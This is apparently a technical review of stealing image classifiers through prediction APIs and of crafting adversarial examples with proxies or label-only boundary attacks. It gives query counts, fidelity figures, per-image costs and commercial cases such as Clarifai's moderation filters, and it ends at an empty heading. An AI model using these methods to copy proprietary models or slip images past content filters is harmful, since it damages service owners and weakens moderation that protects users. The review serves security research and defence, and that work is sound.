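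*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared label-only and confidence-score access on small models, most of them trained on survey, medical and census data. Each score gives the attacker an equation in the unknown weights. Two-class logistic regressions took 41 queries to copy on average and never more than 113. A five-class model with 530 parameters took only 265 queries to match on 99.96% of test inputs, because each answer contains five scores. A neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy. The copy agreed with it on 98.68% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

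Decision trees yield no such equations, but an attacker can still use their confidence scores to copy them. Each path through a tree ends in a leaf, which has a label and a score. Two leaves might both have the label "bad credit", one with a score of 71% and the other with 84%. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and a change in the score shows that the input has moved to another leaf, even if the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy two trees on the commercial service BigML exactly, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

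They then removed the scores. One of their label-only attacks extended Lowd and Meek's method from linear classifiers to more complex models, and another drew on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The copies still agreed with their victims on over 99% of the input space. But for neural networks and multiclass regressions, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. (The factor of 13 for LeNet-5, from the cryptographic attacks, lies well within this range.)

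Copying a neural network with confidence scores took 5,410 queries on average. If label-only access required a hundred times as many, the attack would take about 541,000 queries and cost about $270 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that label-only extraction would remain attractive to some attackers.

### Larger image classifiers

Modern image classifiers have millions of weights, so attackers train proxies instead of solving for the weights. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained proxies on random photographs from outside the victim's task, and reported that a reasonable copy of one image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

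Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. They found six that compared labels with scores, including *Knockoff Nets*, and all six concluded that scores gave a better proxy. The size of the advantage varied enormously. Three of the six attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10's small photographs, using images from other collections:

- ActiveThief, a 2020 attack that selects its queries by active learning, reached 77.29% fidelity with 10,000 scores and 64.23% with 10,000 labels.
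- InverseNet, a 2021 attack that tries to reconstruct images like those the victim trained on, reached 77.80% with scores and 75.40% with labels, also with 10,000 queries.
- Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, retested Knockoff Nets with 100,000 queries. The proxy's accuracy was 88.20% with scores and 53.60% with labels, against 94.60% for the victim.

In ActiveThief, a proxy trained on 30,000 labels reached 78.36% fidelity, slightly higher than with 10,000 scores, so tripling the queries made up for the missing scores. The extra 20,000 queries would cost roughly $20 to $200 at the 2018 prices given earlier. With 120,000 labels, fidelity rose to 84.99%.

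### Data-free attacks

An attacker may have no suitable photographs at all. Data-free attacks create the queries with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains the generator and the proxy together:

1. The generator turns a batch of random numbers into images.
2. The attacker sends the images to the victim and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains the proxy to give the same answers.
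4. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next images make the proxy and the victim disagree more, then goes back to step 1.

Images on which the two models disagree are the ones from which the proxy has most to learn. But adjusting the generator in step 4 requires the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the image, and half of that gradient belongs to the victim. An attack called DFME, published in 2021, estimates it from the scores. Write $D(x)$ for the distance between the two models' outputs on image $x$. The attacker adds a small random change $\epsilon u$ to the image, queries the victim again and computes

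$$\frac{D(x + \epsilon u) - D(x)}{\epsilon}$$

which approximates the slope of the disagreement in the direction $u$. With labels, the victim's answer is almost always the same for both images, so the estimate contains nothing about the victim's gradient.

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoids estimating the victim's gradient by sending the generator's gradient through the proxy alone. A generator trained only this way may produce images of just a few classes, so *DaST* gives it a separate branch for each class and penalises it when the proxy doesn't classify an image as the intended class. The victim's classification would be better for this, but using it would require the victim's gradient.

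Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, train two proxies, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and have the generator look for images on which they disagree with each other. Both gradients are then available without any query. The method relies on the triangle inequality, where $T$ is the victim:

$$\lVert S_1(x) - S_2(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert S_1(x) - T(x) \rVert + \lVert S_2(x) - T(x) \rVert$$

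If one proxy gives "airplane" 90% and the other gives it 20%, their errors must add up to at least 70 percentage points, whatever the victim's score is. Proxies that agree can still be wrong, however. If both give "airplane" 90% and the victim gives it 10%, each is off by 80 points, but the generator isn't rewarded for producing that image.

The second proxy also helps an attacker who has scores. DFME uses two queries to estimate the gradient for every five it uses to train the proxy, and the two-proxy method doesn't need those two. Beetham and colleagues compared both methods' gradient estimates with the gradient computed from the victim's weights, and theirs was closer in both the label-only and score settings.

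### The same attacks with and without scores

In the table, F stands for fidelity and A for accuracy. The last two columns give the share of altered images that fooled the victim in an untargeted attack with several small steps. The permitted changes to the images differ between studies, so these rates are comparable only within a study.

| Attack and victim | Queries | Proxy, with scores | Proxy, with labels | Victim fooled, with scores | Victim fooled, with labels |
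|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, small neural networks | 5,410 on average with scores, up to 100 times as many with labels | Over 99.9% F | Over 99% F | Not tested | Not tested |
| ActiveThief, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 77.29% F | 64.23% F | No paired figure | No paired figure |
| InverseNet, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 77.80% F | 75.40% F | No paired figure | No paired figure |
| Knockoff Nets, retested by Atli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 88.20% A | 53.60% A | No paired figure | No paired figure |
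| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 88.10% A | 68.40% A | 83.59% | 54.71% |
| Dual Students, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 91.34% A | 78.72% A | 91.04% | 62.21% |
| DFMS, refined with Dual Students, CIFAR-10 | About 20 million | 89.38% A | 85.06% A | 81.04% | 73.08% |
| DaST, local digit classifier | Until training converged | 97.82% A | 83.95% A | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| DaST, digit classifier on Microsoft Azure | 2 million with scores, 20 million with labels | 79.35% A | 90.75% A | 96.42% | 98.35% |

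DFMS is a data-free attack from 2022 whose generator imitates a set of computer-drawn shapes. It has a version designed for labels, and of the three data-free attacks on CIFAR-10, it lost the least accuracy when confidence scores were hidden. DFME, which depends on scores for its gradient, lost far more. Some of the measured loss in accuracy therefore comes from using an attack built for scores when only labels are available.

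Training choices also affect accuracy. Beetham and colleagues first ran DFME on labels with cross-entropy and got an accuracy of 56.35%. A different loss function raised it to 68.40%, the figure in the table. This 12-point gain is nearly as large as the one Dual Students got from using confidence scores instead of labels.

The difficulty of the task matters even more. With Dual Students, using labels alone instead of confidence scores lowered the proxy's accuracy by only 0.1 points on handwritten digits and 0.3 on photographs of house numbers, but by 10.6 on clothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 45.32% to 9.77%. Dual Students has no mechanism to make its generator cover all the classes evenly. DFMS does, and its proxy's accuracy on the same task fell less, from 44.86% to 35.78%.

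Dual Students reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5.54 million queries with confidence scores, but only 78.72% after 20 million with labels alone. Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries needed for 80% by more than 3.6. More queries also help the label-only attack, but 20 million would already cost $20,000 to $200,000 at $1 to $10 per thousand. Hiding the number of classes as well made little further difference, since the label-only attack still reached 74.95% when the attacker had to discover the classes during the attack.

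The Azure result shows that confidence scores do not always help. The label-only attack did better on quality, although it took ten times as many queries to converge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the victim was too simple, with an accuracy of only 91.93%, and that the proxy overfitted its scores. The same Azure tutorial model was also unusually vulnerable to the 2016 method in tests by Wang and colleagues.

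### How much the labels are worth to someone seeking adversarial examples

Beetham and colleagues report two reference points for attacks on CIFAR-10 that change each pixel by at most 3/255. An attacker with the victim's weights fooled the victim 96.78% of the time. An attacker with an independent proxy, trained on the victim's training data without any queries, fooled it 55.01% of the time.

Attacks using proxies trained on scores fooled the victim 81% to 91% of the time, compared with 55% to 73% for proxies trained on labels. The label-only proxies improved on the independent one by 0 to 18 points. Targeted attacks succeeded 28.33% of the time with the independent proxy, 31% to 43% with the label-only proxies, and 51% to 62% with the proxies trained on scores. Hiding the scores removed much, but seldom all, of the attacker's gain from querying.

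In the DaST experiment on a local digit classifier, the label-only attacker would have had more success without querying the victim. Attacks built on an independent proxy trained on the public MNIST images fooled the victim 85.70% of the time, against 64.61% for attacks built on the proxy trained on the victim's labels. Someone attacking a private service may not have the data to train an independent proxy.

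Beetham and colleagues also chose a small permitted change, 3/255, because their attacks approached 100% success at larger settings, where differences between methods disappear. They show this only for proxies trained on scores, so it is unclear how fast the label-only proxies catch up as the permitted change grows.

### What a well-equipped attacker can do with labels alone

*Attackers Can Do Better* also reports the largest set of label-only experiments. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tried 180 configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, combining three proxy architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The images came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes) or from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

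The table shows fidelity to the most accurate victim, ResNet-34, a 34-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The queries are random samples from each source.

| Proxy and source of images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 81.79% | 90.91% | 92.73% | 95.16% | 96.84% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 73.41% | 84.06% | 86.38% | 89.12% | 91.76% |
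| Pretrained ResNet-18, generated images | 67.10% | 72.14% | 70.63% | 69.16% | 74.00% |
| SimpleNet trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 48.16% | 71.49% | 79.27% | 85.55% | 90.33% |

Against the other two victims, the ResNet-18 proxy reached 77.28% and 78.78% with 45,000 generated images. When active learning chose the images, the proxy reached 76% to 79% with 10,000. Dual Students had reached 78.72% accuracy on the same task with 20 million labels. An attacker with a public image generator can therefore avoid most of the queries that made data-free attacks look impractical, at least for classes as common as cats and airplanes.

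High fidelity partly reflects how easy the task is. In the strongest case, the victim was right on 97.14% of test images and the proxy on 96.49%, so they had to agree on at least 93.63%, even if the proxy had learned nothing specific to the victim. The proxy reproduced 98.18% of the victim's correct answers but only 51.40% of its mistakes. *Attackers Can Do Better* concludes that a more accurate victim is easier to copy because the proxy has fewer mistakes to learn.

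The same study suggests that fidelity is an unreliable measure of danger. The researchers made adversarial examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the proxy, and between 0% and 16% of them transferred. They suspect that the changes were too small. This fits the earlier finding that examples that barely cross the proxy's boundary transfer badly when the gradients match only weakly.

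None of the 180 configurations used scores, so the study doesn't measure how much scores would have helped. The nearest comparison is with Jagielski and colleagues, who reached 91.39% fidelity with 1,000 scores, while the best label-only ResNet-18 proxy in a similar set-up reached 84.23%. The seven-point difference is only a rough guide, because the victim models differed and Jagielski and colleagues also trained their proxy on unlabelled images.

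### Pretrained proxies

A pretrained network has already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes from a large public image collection, so the attacker needs the victim's answers only to learn how those features map onto the victim's classes. In the table above, the pretrained ResNet-34 proxy beat the SimpleNet trained from scratch by 34 points at 1,000 queries and by 6.5 at 45,000. The two networks also differ in architecture, so we can't attribute the whole gap to pretraining, but the way it narrows is consistent with pretraining mainly replacing queries.

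Raj and Varma (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied attacks in which both the victim and the proxy start from public models. They trained only the final layer of several public networks on CIFAR-10, then attacked these victims with 5,000 labels for ImageNet photographs. For the proxy, they retrained only the final layer of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. The proxy agreed with a ResNet-18 victim on 73.20% of test images and with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28%.

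When the attacker and the victim use the same public network, the only secret is the final layer, which for ten classes has about 10,000 of the model's 303 million weights. The attacker can compute the features of any image locally, and so only has to copy a linear classifier, the type of model that is easiest to copy from labels.

A pretrained proxy also helps against other victims. Against the ResNet-18 victim, a ResNet-34 proxy reached 64.53% agreement, while a vision transformer from CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images, reached 77.12%. Agreement was much lower on tasks with more classes. Even when the victim and proxy were both ViT-L/16 networks, it was 60.52% for 67 types of indoor scene and 62.94% for 256 types of object. With 256 classes, 5,000 queries provide only about 20 labels per class.

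These results show that pretraining lets a proxy learn more from the same number of labels. It plausibly also narrows the gap between labels and scores, but this is less certain because Raj and Varma did not test scores. A proxy with good features has less left to learn, so the additional information in each score should help less. Once a label-only proxy reaches 94% agreement, scores can add at most six percentage points.

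The retest of Knockoff Nets by Atli and colleagues seems to point the other way, because their proxies lost 35 points of accuracy without scores even though they were pretrained. But an accuracy of 53.60% after 100,000 labels is hard to reconcile with Raj and Varma's results. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 victims whose developers had retrained every layer reached accuracies between 91% and 95% with 5,000 labels for ImageNet photographs. A weaker proxy or unsuitable training settings probably account for much of the loss in the Knockoff Nets retest, so a defender shouldn't count on a 35-point advantage from withholding scores.

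### Why few published attacks can be compared

Running the same attack with and without confidence scores measures their effect much better than comparing results from different papers. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows: four kinds of image data, three kinds of victim output, and whether the proxy has the victim's architecture. This gives 24 combinations. A quarter of them have no published attack, and more than half have at most three. A label-only attack and a score-based attack from different combinations may also differ in data or architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

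Experiments also differ in pretraining, which can change the result by more than access to confidence scores does. Only 18 of the 47 papers report whether the proxy was pretrained, and only seven report whether the victim was.

Query counts are also less precise than they look, because some papers report how many queries the attack needed before the proxy stopped improving, and others report the query limit. An attack with a limit of 20 million queries might have done as well with five million. The papers also share no single measure of success. The review excludes papers that measured only transfer, although transfer is the result that matters most to someone making adversarial examples.

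Researchers disagree on which kind of access is standard. Raj and Varma restricted their tests to labels because many commercial services return nothing else, whereas *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes training on the returned probabilities as the standard setting.

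## Comparisons with attacks that estimate the gradient without a proxy

An attacker who sees only labels can do without a proxy by finding a point on the victim's decision boundary, querying small random variations of it, and using the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. This boundary attack needs new queries for every image, while a proxy takes many queries to train but can then be used on any number of images. Which approach needs fewer queries overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter and how often the proxy's examples transfer to the victim.

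### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

The first attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack of 2018, starts from an image that the victim misclassifies and takes random steps along the boundary, keeping those that lead closer to the original image. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) report in *Guessing Smart* that it typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries. It discards every step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary, even though those steps also carry information.

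Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Let $x$ be a point on the boundary, $u_1, \ldots, u_B$ random directions of length one, and $\delta$ a small step. Let $\phi$ be +1 where the victim gives a wrong label and −1 where it gives the original label. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

The attacker adds up the directions that led to a wrong label and subtracts those that led back to the original one.

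The earlier classifier, which answers "yes" when $3x_1 + 4x_2 > 5$, shows why this points straight across the boundary. The point (1, 0.5) lies on its boundary, and the normal (the perpendicular) there is (0.6, 0.8). If the original image is a "no", then "yes" counts as success. A step in the direction (1, 0) gives "yes", and so does a step in the direction (−0.28, 0.96), its mirror image on the other side of the normal. The two directions are equally likely, and their average is (0.36, 0.48), which lies along the normal. Every direction has a mirror image like this, so the sideways parts cancel. Directions that lead to "no" count with their signs reversed, so they also push the average towards "yes".

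The argument assumes a flat boundary, but mirror-image steps can get different labels when the boundary is curved. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the average direction disappears as $\delta$ shrinks, and that $\delta$ should be inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

With a limited number of queries, chance matters much more than curvature. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derive the accuracy of a closely related estimate that uses $q$ perpendicular directions. When $q$ is much smaller than the number of inputs $d$, its expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

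$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

For a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, 200 queries give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.03, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,400 queries. An attacker whose proxy gradient already has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient gets the same accuracy without those queries.

After each estimate, HopSkipJump steps further into the wrong class, then uses a binary search along the line towards the original image to return to the boundary. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the previous one. The table gives the median size of the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

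| Victim | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Any wrong label | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Any wrong label | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Chosen label | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | Any wrong label | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | Chosen label | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

After 1,000 queries, the changes to about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images were no larger than 8/255 (0.031 on this scale). With 5,000 to 10,000 queries, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 made changes about as small as those made by white-box attacks.

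### Searching for the shortest way to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the labels into a quantity that changes smoothly. For an original image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, they define the distance to the nearest wrong label in the direction $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right) \neq y_0\right\}$$

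The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest $g$. In the two-input example, starting from (0, 0), the distance to the boundary is 1.667 in the direction (1, 0), 1.25 in the direction (0, 1) and 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A slight turn changes the distance slightly, so the attacker can tell whether the turn helped, even though the label at any fixed point stays the same.

Each value of $g$ requires a binary search. The attacker measures $g$ for the current direction and for several slightly different ones, estimates the slope from the differences, and changes direction to shorten the distance. This works even if the victim model has no gradient, and Cheng and colleagues also used it to fool a classifier made of many decision trees, with up to 30,000 queries.

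On handwritten digits, the method found slightly smaller changes with 51,683 queries than the Boundary Attack found with 143,357. But Brunner and colleagues couldn't confirm this advantage in a harder test. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with 15,000 queries per image, the method succeeded 7% of the time and the Boundary Attack 33%.

A 2020 successor, Sign-OPT, avoids most of the binary searches. It tries a new direction at the old distance, and if the label there is wrong, the decision boundary must be closer in the new direction. This takes one query but doesn't show how much closer.

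Another successor, RayS, searches only directions that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down, as the fast gradient sign method does. It flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a search, given enough queries, approaches the result of the fast gradient sign method with full access to the model. It also cites evidence that an attacker needs only some of the signs. With the right signs for the 20% to 30% of pixels that matter most, attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet succeeded more than 70% of the time.

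### When a proxy becomes cheaper

Suppose an attacker needs $N$ labels to train a proxy and one more query to test each finished example. A boundary attack needs $n$ queries per image. For $m$ images the proxy costs $N + m$ queries and the boundary attack $nm$, so they break even at

$$m = \frac{N}{n-1}$$

This treats both attacks as equally successful. If a share $t$ of the proxy's examples and a share $s$ of the boundary attack's examples succeed, the cost per success is equal at

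$$m = \frac{N}{nt/s - 1}$$

The table applies both formulas to proxies from earlier sections. For the boundary attack, it uses HopSkipJump's medians, so $s$ is one half. Half the digit images needed changes of at most 0.235 after 1,000 queries, and half the CIFAR-10 images needed at most 0.008 (2/255) after 5,000 queries.

| Proxy | Labels | Success rate | Break-even, per image | Break-even, per success |
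|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind's digit classifier | 6,400 | 73.67% at 0.25 | 7 images | 5 images |
| Juuti and colleagues, local digit classifier | 102,400 | 24.4% at 0.25 | 103 images | 211 images |
| Dual Students, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 62.21% at 3/255 | About 4,000 images | About 3,200 images |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because HopSkipJump was tested on different victims. The proxy attacks were also allowed slightly larger changes, which makes their results look slightly better. Still, the number of images an attacker must target before training a proxy saves queries overall ranges from a handful, against an easy victim, to thousands, for a data-free proxy of a classifier of small photographs.

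Training an independent proxy takes no queries. Beetham and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, and its adversarial examples fooled the victim 55.01% of the time at 3/255. An attacker could try the proxy's examples first and run a boundary attack only on the images that fail. If those images are no harder to attack than the rest, this lowers the average from 5,000 queries per image to about 2,250.

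Queries may also differ in cost. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes that attackers minimise total cost instead of the number of queries. For example, a boundary attack is risky against a content filter that suspends accounts for uploading too many forbidden images. About half the random variations around a boundary point fall on the forbidden side, so getting a single image past the filter could trigger hundreds of warnings.

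The break-even calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who needs one particular image to succeed. If the proxy's example fails, more queries along the proxy's gradient achieve little. When Brunner and colleagues tested a pure transfer attack on ImageNet, it made the classifier output the chosen class for 7% of images after 500 queries and 9% after 15,000. Over the same range, the Boundary Attack rose from 1% to 33%.

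### Proxies that guide the search

Brunner and colleagues combined the two. Their attack still draws random steps along the boundary, but adds to each one a component from the proxy's gradient:

$$\eta' = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{\text{proxy}}$$

They recommend a weight $w$ of at most 0.5, so that the steps still cover every direction and a misleading proxy slows the attack without stopping it. Two other techniques need no proxy. One draws smooth noise patterns instead of changing each pixel independently, and the other concentrates the change where the current image and the original differ most.

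The proxy helped less than the other aids. It raised the Boundary Attack's success rate after 15,000 queries from 33% to 38%, while the two other aids together raised it to 80%, and all three aids together raised it to 85%. This proxy was weak, with a transfer rate of 9%. In a 2018 competition that allowed 1,000 queries per image, the same researchers used two stronger proxies, which reduced the median size of the changes by 37%.

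Their results are also relevant to how much hiding scores protects a classifier. An earlier attack that estimates gradients from scores needed a median of 11,550 queries per image for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Its label-only version needed a median of 2.48 million when Brunner and colleagues tested it, but their own label-only attack needed 5,432. The studies limited the changes to images differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 200-fold increase came from adapting an attack designed for scores, as with the data-free attacks in the previous section.

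In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) follow the proxy's gradient until progress stalls, then switch to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate.

Ma and colleagues instead measure how useful the proxy is at every step. Their method, Prior-OPT, uses a binary search to find how much the distance to the boundary changes in the direction the proxy suggests, and weights that direction accordingly. It combines a batch of random directions into one and measures that in the same way. If the proxy's gradient has a cosine of $\alpha$ with the true one, and $q$ counts the proxy's direction and the random ones together, the combined estimate satisfies

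$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1}{d-1}$$

With 150,528 input dimensions, 200 random directions and a proxy gradient that has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the combined estimate typically has a cosine of 0.104, almost all of it from the proxy. If the proxy is useless, the cosine is 0.029, the same as with random directions alone, and the attacker wastes only the queries for the extra binary searches, usually a few dozen.

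The table compares attacks with and without proxies at fixed query budgets. The attack without a proxy is the Boundary Attack in the first row, HopSkipJump in the next three and Sign-OPT in the rest. "Average change" is the square root of the mean squared change per pixel.

| Victim and goal | Permitted change | Queries | Without proxy | With proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, chosen label | Average of 13/255 | 15,000 | 33% | 38% |
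| VGG-16, any wrong label | 10% of the image's length as a vector | 250 | 10.2% | 69.2% |
| VGG-16, any wrong label | Same | 1,000 | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, any wrong label | Same | 1,000 | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| CLIP, any wrong label | Average of 8/255 | 1,000 | 13.4% | 31.3% (two proxies) |
| CLIP, any wrong label | Same | 10,000 | 19.4% | 73.4% (two proxies) |
| GC ViT, chosen label | Same | 5,000 | 8.5% | 24.7% (two proxies) |
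| GC ViT, chosen label | Same | 20,000 | 61.2% | 60.7% (two proxies) |

Proxies help most when queries are scarce. Against GC ViT, a vision transformer, the attack with two proxies was far ahead after 5,000 queries but had no advantage after 20,000. Against CLIP, however, the advantage grew with the number of queries. The proxies were trained on ImageNet and CLIP on captioned images, so a proxy can help even when its training was very different from the victim's. With five proxies, the success rate against CLIP reached 89.8%.

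Ma and colleagues also removed the random directions, leaving only the proxies' gradients. Against GC ViT, this version produced the chosen result for 2% to 3% of images with one proxy and 12% to 13% with two. These rates did not change between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so the attack needed the random directions to keep improving.

The starting point also matters. When Ma and colleagues started the search from an adversarial example made on the proxy, the success rate against Inception-v4 after 1,000 queries rose from 17.8% to 64.7%.

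All three studies used public models as proxies, most of them trained on the same image collection as the victim, instead of training a proxy on the victim's labels. An attacker with no public model for the victim's task would first have to query the victim for labels and train a proxy on them, and that proxy might approximate the victim's gradients less accurately.

### Recent comparisons

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 earlier attacks with a new one that adds momentum to the search. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with 2,000 queries, the best attack with proxies needed an average change of about 5/255, the best without one about 7/255, and HopSkipJump 22/255. After 10,000 queries the first two were almost equal, at 1.5/255 and 1.8/255. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries,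 an attack without a proxy did best.

Much recent work deals with the first few hundred queries of a targeted attack. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacker must first find any direction that leads to the chosen class. They took the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, and checked whether moving the original in that direction ever produced the chosen label. On ImageNet it did so 10.12% of the time when the other image belonged to the chosen class, and 0.52% when it did not. Their attack therefore tries many varied directions taken from images of the chosen class, with one query each, and then refines one that works. It uses no proxy, and it had the highest success rate of six attacks on three datasets at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

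*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports another targeted attack without a proxy that beat HopSkipJump and three later methods with fewer than 1,000 queries. The exact rankings may not be reliable, because the researchers in all these comparisons tested their own attack against others, and the 2018 result of Cheng and colleagues was not confirmed. The overall reduction in queries since the first boundary attack is clearer, and *Rewriting the Budget* puts it at one to three orders of magnitude.

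### What poor transfer is worth to a defender

A boundary attack doesn't need a proxy, so it remains available to an attacker even if a defender makes proxies useless, for instance by training the victim so that its gradients are perpendicular to those of public models. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within about 4/255 of the original for half the images, using 5,000 queries each. At the 2018 prices of $1 to $10 per thousand queries, that costs $5 to $50 per image.

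Someone who wants to get a single image past a filter can easily afford this. Altering 10,000 images would cost $50,000 to $500,000, whereas a proxy that transferred well would cost little more for 10,000 images than for one. Poor transfer therefore protects a service much better against bulk attacks than against an attacker with one important image.

Adversarial training lowers the success of both kinds of attack. In tests by Park and colleagues, it reduced HopSkipJump's success rate against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after 1,000 queries from 60.5% to 22.1%, and that of their hybrid with the same proxy from 79.2% to 22.5%. It also reduced the victim's accuracy on ordinary images from 93.07% to 67.24%. Defenders can also look for signs of a boundary attack, which sends the service thousands of nearly identical images.

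## Evidence from commercial services, incidents and official guidance

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers trained the victim model themselves. Even in the 2016 tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, they supplied the data the services used to build the classifiers. There is less evidence about the models that companies run for paying customers, and most of it covers only part of the attack. The table lists the best-documented cases.

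| Case | Attacker | What the attacker saw | Proxy trained on the answers? | Proxy's gradients used against the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, Amazon and Google (2016) | Researchers | Labels (scores discarded) | Yes | Yes |
| Clarifai image filters (2018) | Researchers | Scores | No | No |
| Proofpoint e-mail filter (2019) | Researchers | Scores | Yes | Not reported |
| Google Translate and Systran (2020) | Researchers | Translated text | Yes | Yes |
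| Azure and Clarifai classifiers (2023) | Researchers | Scores | Yes | No, only against local models |
| OpenAI language models (2024) | Researchers | Scores | No | No |
| Phishing-page detector (2022) | Criminals | Unknown | No sign of one | No sign of it |
| Language models copied through resold access (2026) | Companies or criminals | Text | Yes | Not reported |

Only two rows describe an attacker who trained a proxy on answers without scores and then used the proxy's gradients against the live service. Researchers carried out both attacks.

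### Copying image classifiers for a few dollars

Zhao and colleagues attacked four commercial classifiers in 2023. Two ran on Microsoft's Azure platform, which had trained them on photographs of traffic signs and flowers that the researchers uploaded. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, had built the other two for its customers. One sorted images into five categories, including drugs and gore, and the other flagged images as "not safe for work" (NSFW). The researchers didn't know the training data or architecture of either Clarifai model.

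After pretraining the proxy on unlabelled images, the researchers repeatedly submitted queries for the images it was least certain about and trained it on the answers. Microsoft charged $2 per thousand queries and Clarifai charged $1.20.

| Service | Classes | Queries | Cost | Fidelity with random queries | Fidelity with the best of four pretraining methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Azure | 43 | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.84% | 47.21% |
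| Flowers, Azure | 17 | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.35% | 50.00% |
| Content moderation, Clarifai | 5 | 960 | $1.15 | 79.74% | 85.10% |
| NSFW filter, Clarifai | 2 | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.25% | 91.50% |

Fidelity to the NSFW filter reached 95.1% with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. At 1,080 queries, fidelity depended heavily on the pretraining method, ranging from 58.75% to 91.50% across the four methods, while random queries did about as well as chance.

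The 95.1% probably overstates what the attacker learned from Clarifai. The researchers had collected their images by category, 2,500 of each kind, so they could have trained a proxy on their own labels without querying Clarifai. Any two competent classifiers will agree on most images when the two classes are so different. The traffic-sign result is even less impressive, because the attacker queried the same images that Azure had used to train the victim model.

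All four services returned probabilities, so the study doesn't test what happens when a service hides them. Zhao and colleagues also surveyed seven products from Microsoft, Google, Clarifai and the Chinese company Face++. Six returned scores for several classes and one for the top class only. None returned only labels, although Raj and Varma describe label-only services as common.

The seven products cost between $0.30 and $1.50 per thousand queries, near or below the bottom of the $1 to $10 range from 2018.

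Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial examples only on victim models they had trained themselves. With 2,000 queries taken from the victim's own training images, examples made with the fast gradient sign method fooled a classifier of small photographs 82.70% of the time at a change of 0.06 per pixel (about 15/255). When the queries came from a collection of other kinds of image, the success rate against a second classifier was 32.02%, rising to 75.16% at a change of 0.15. Two thousand queries would cost $2.40 at Clarifai's price, but whether a proxy trained on them would fool Clarifai's own filter remains untested.

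### Attacking Clarifai's filters through their scores

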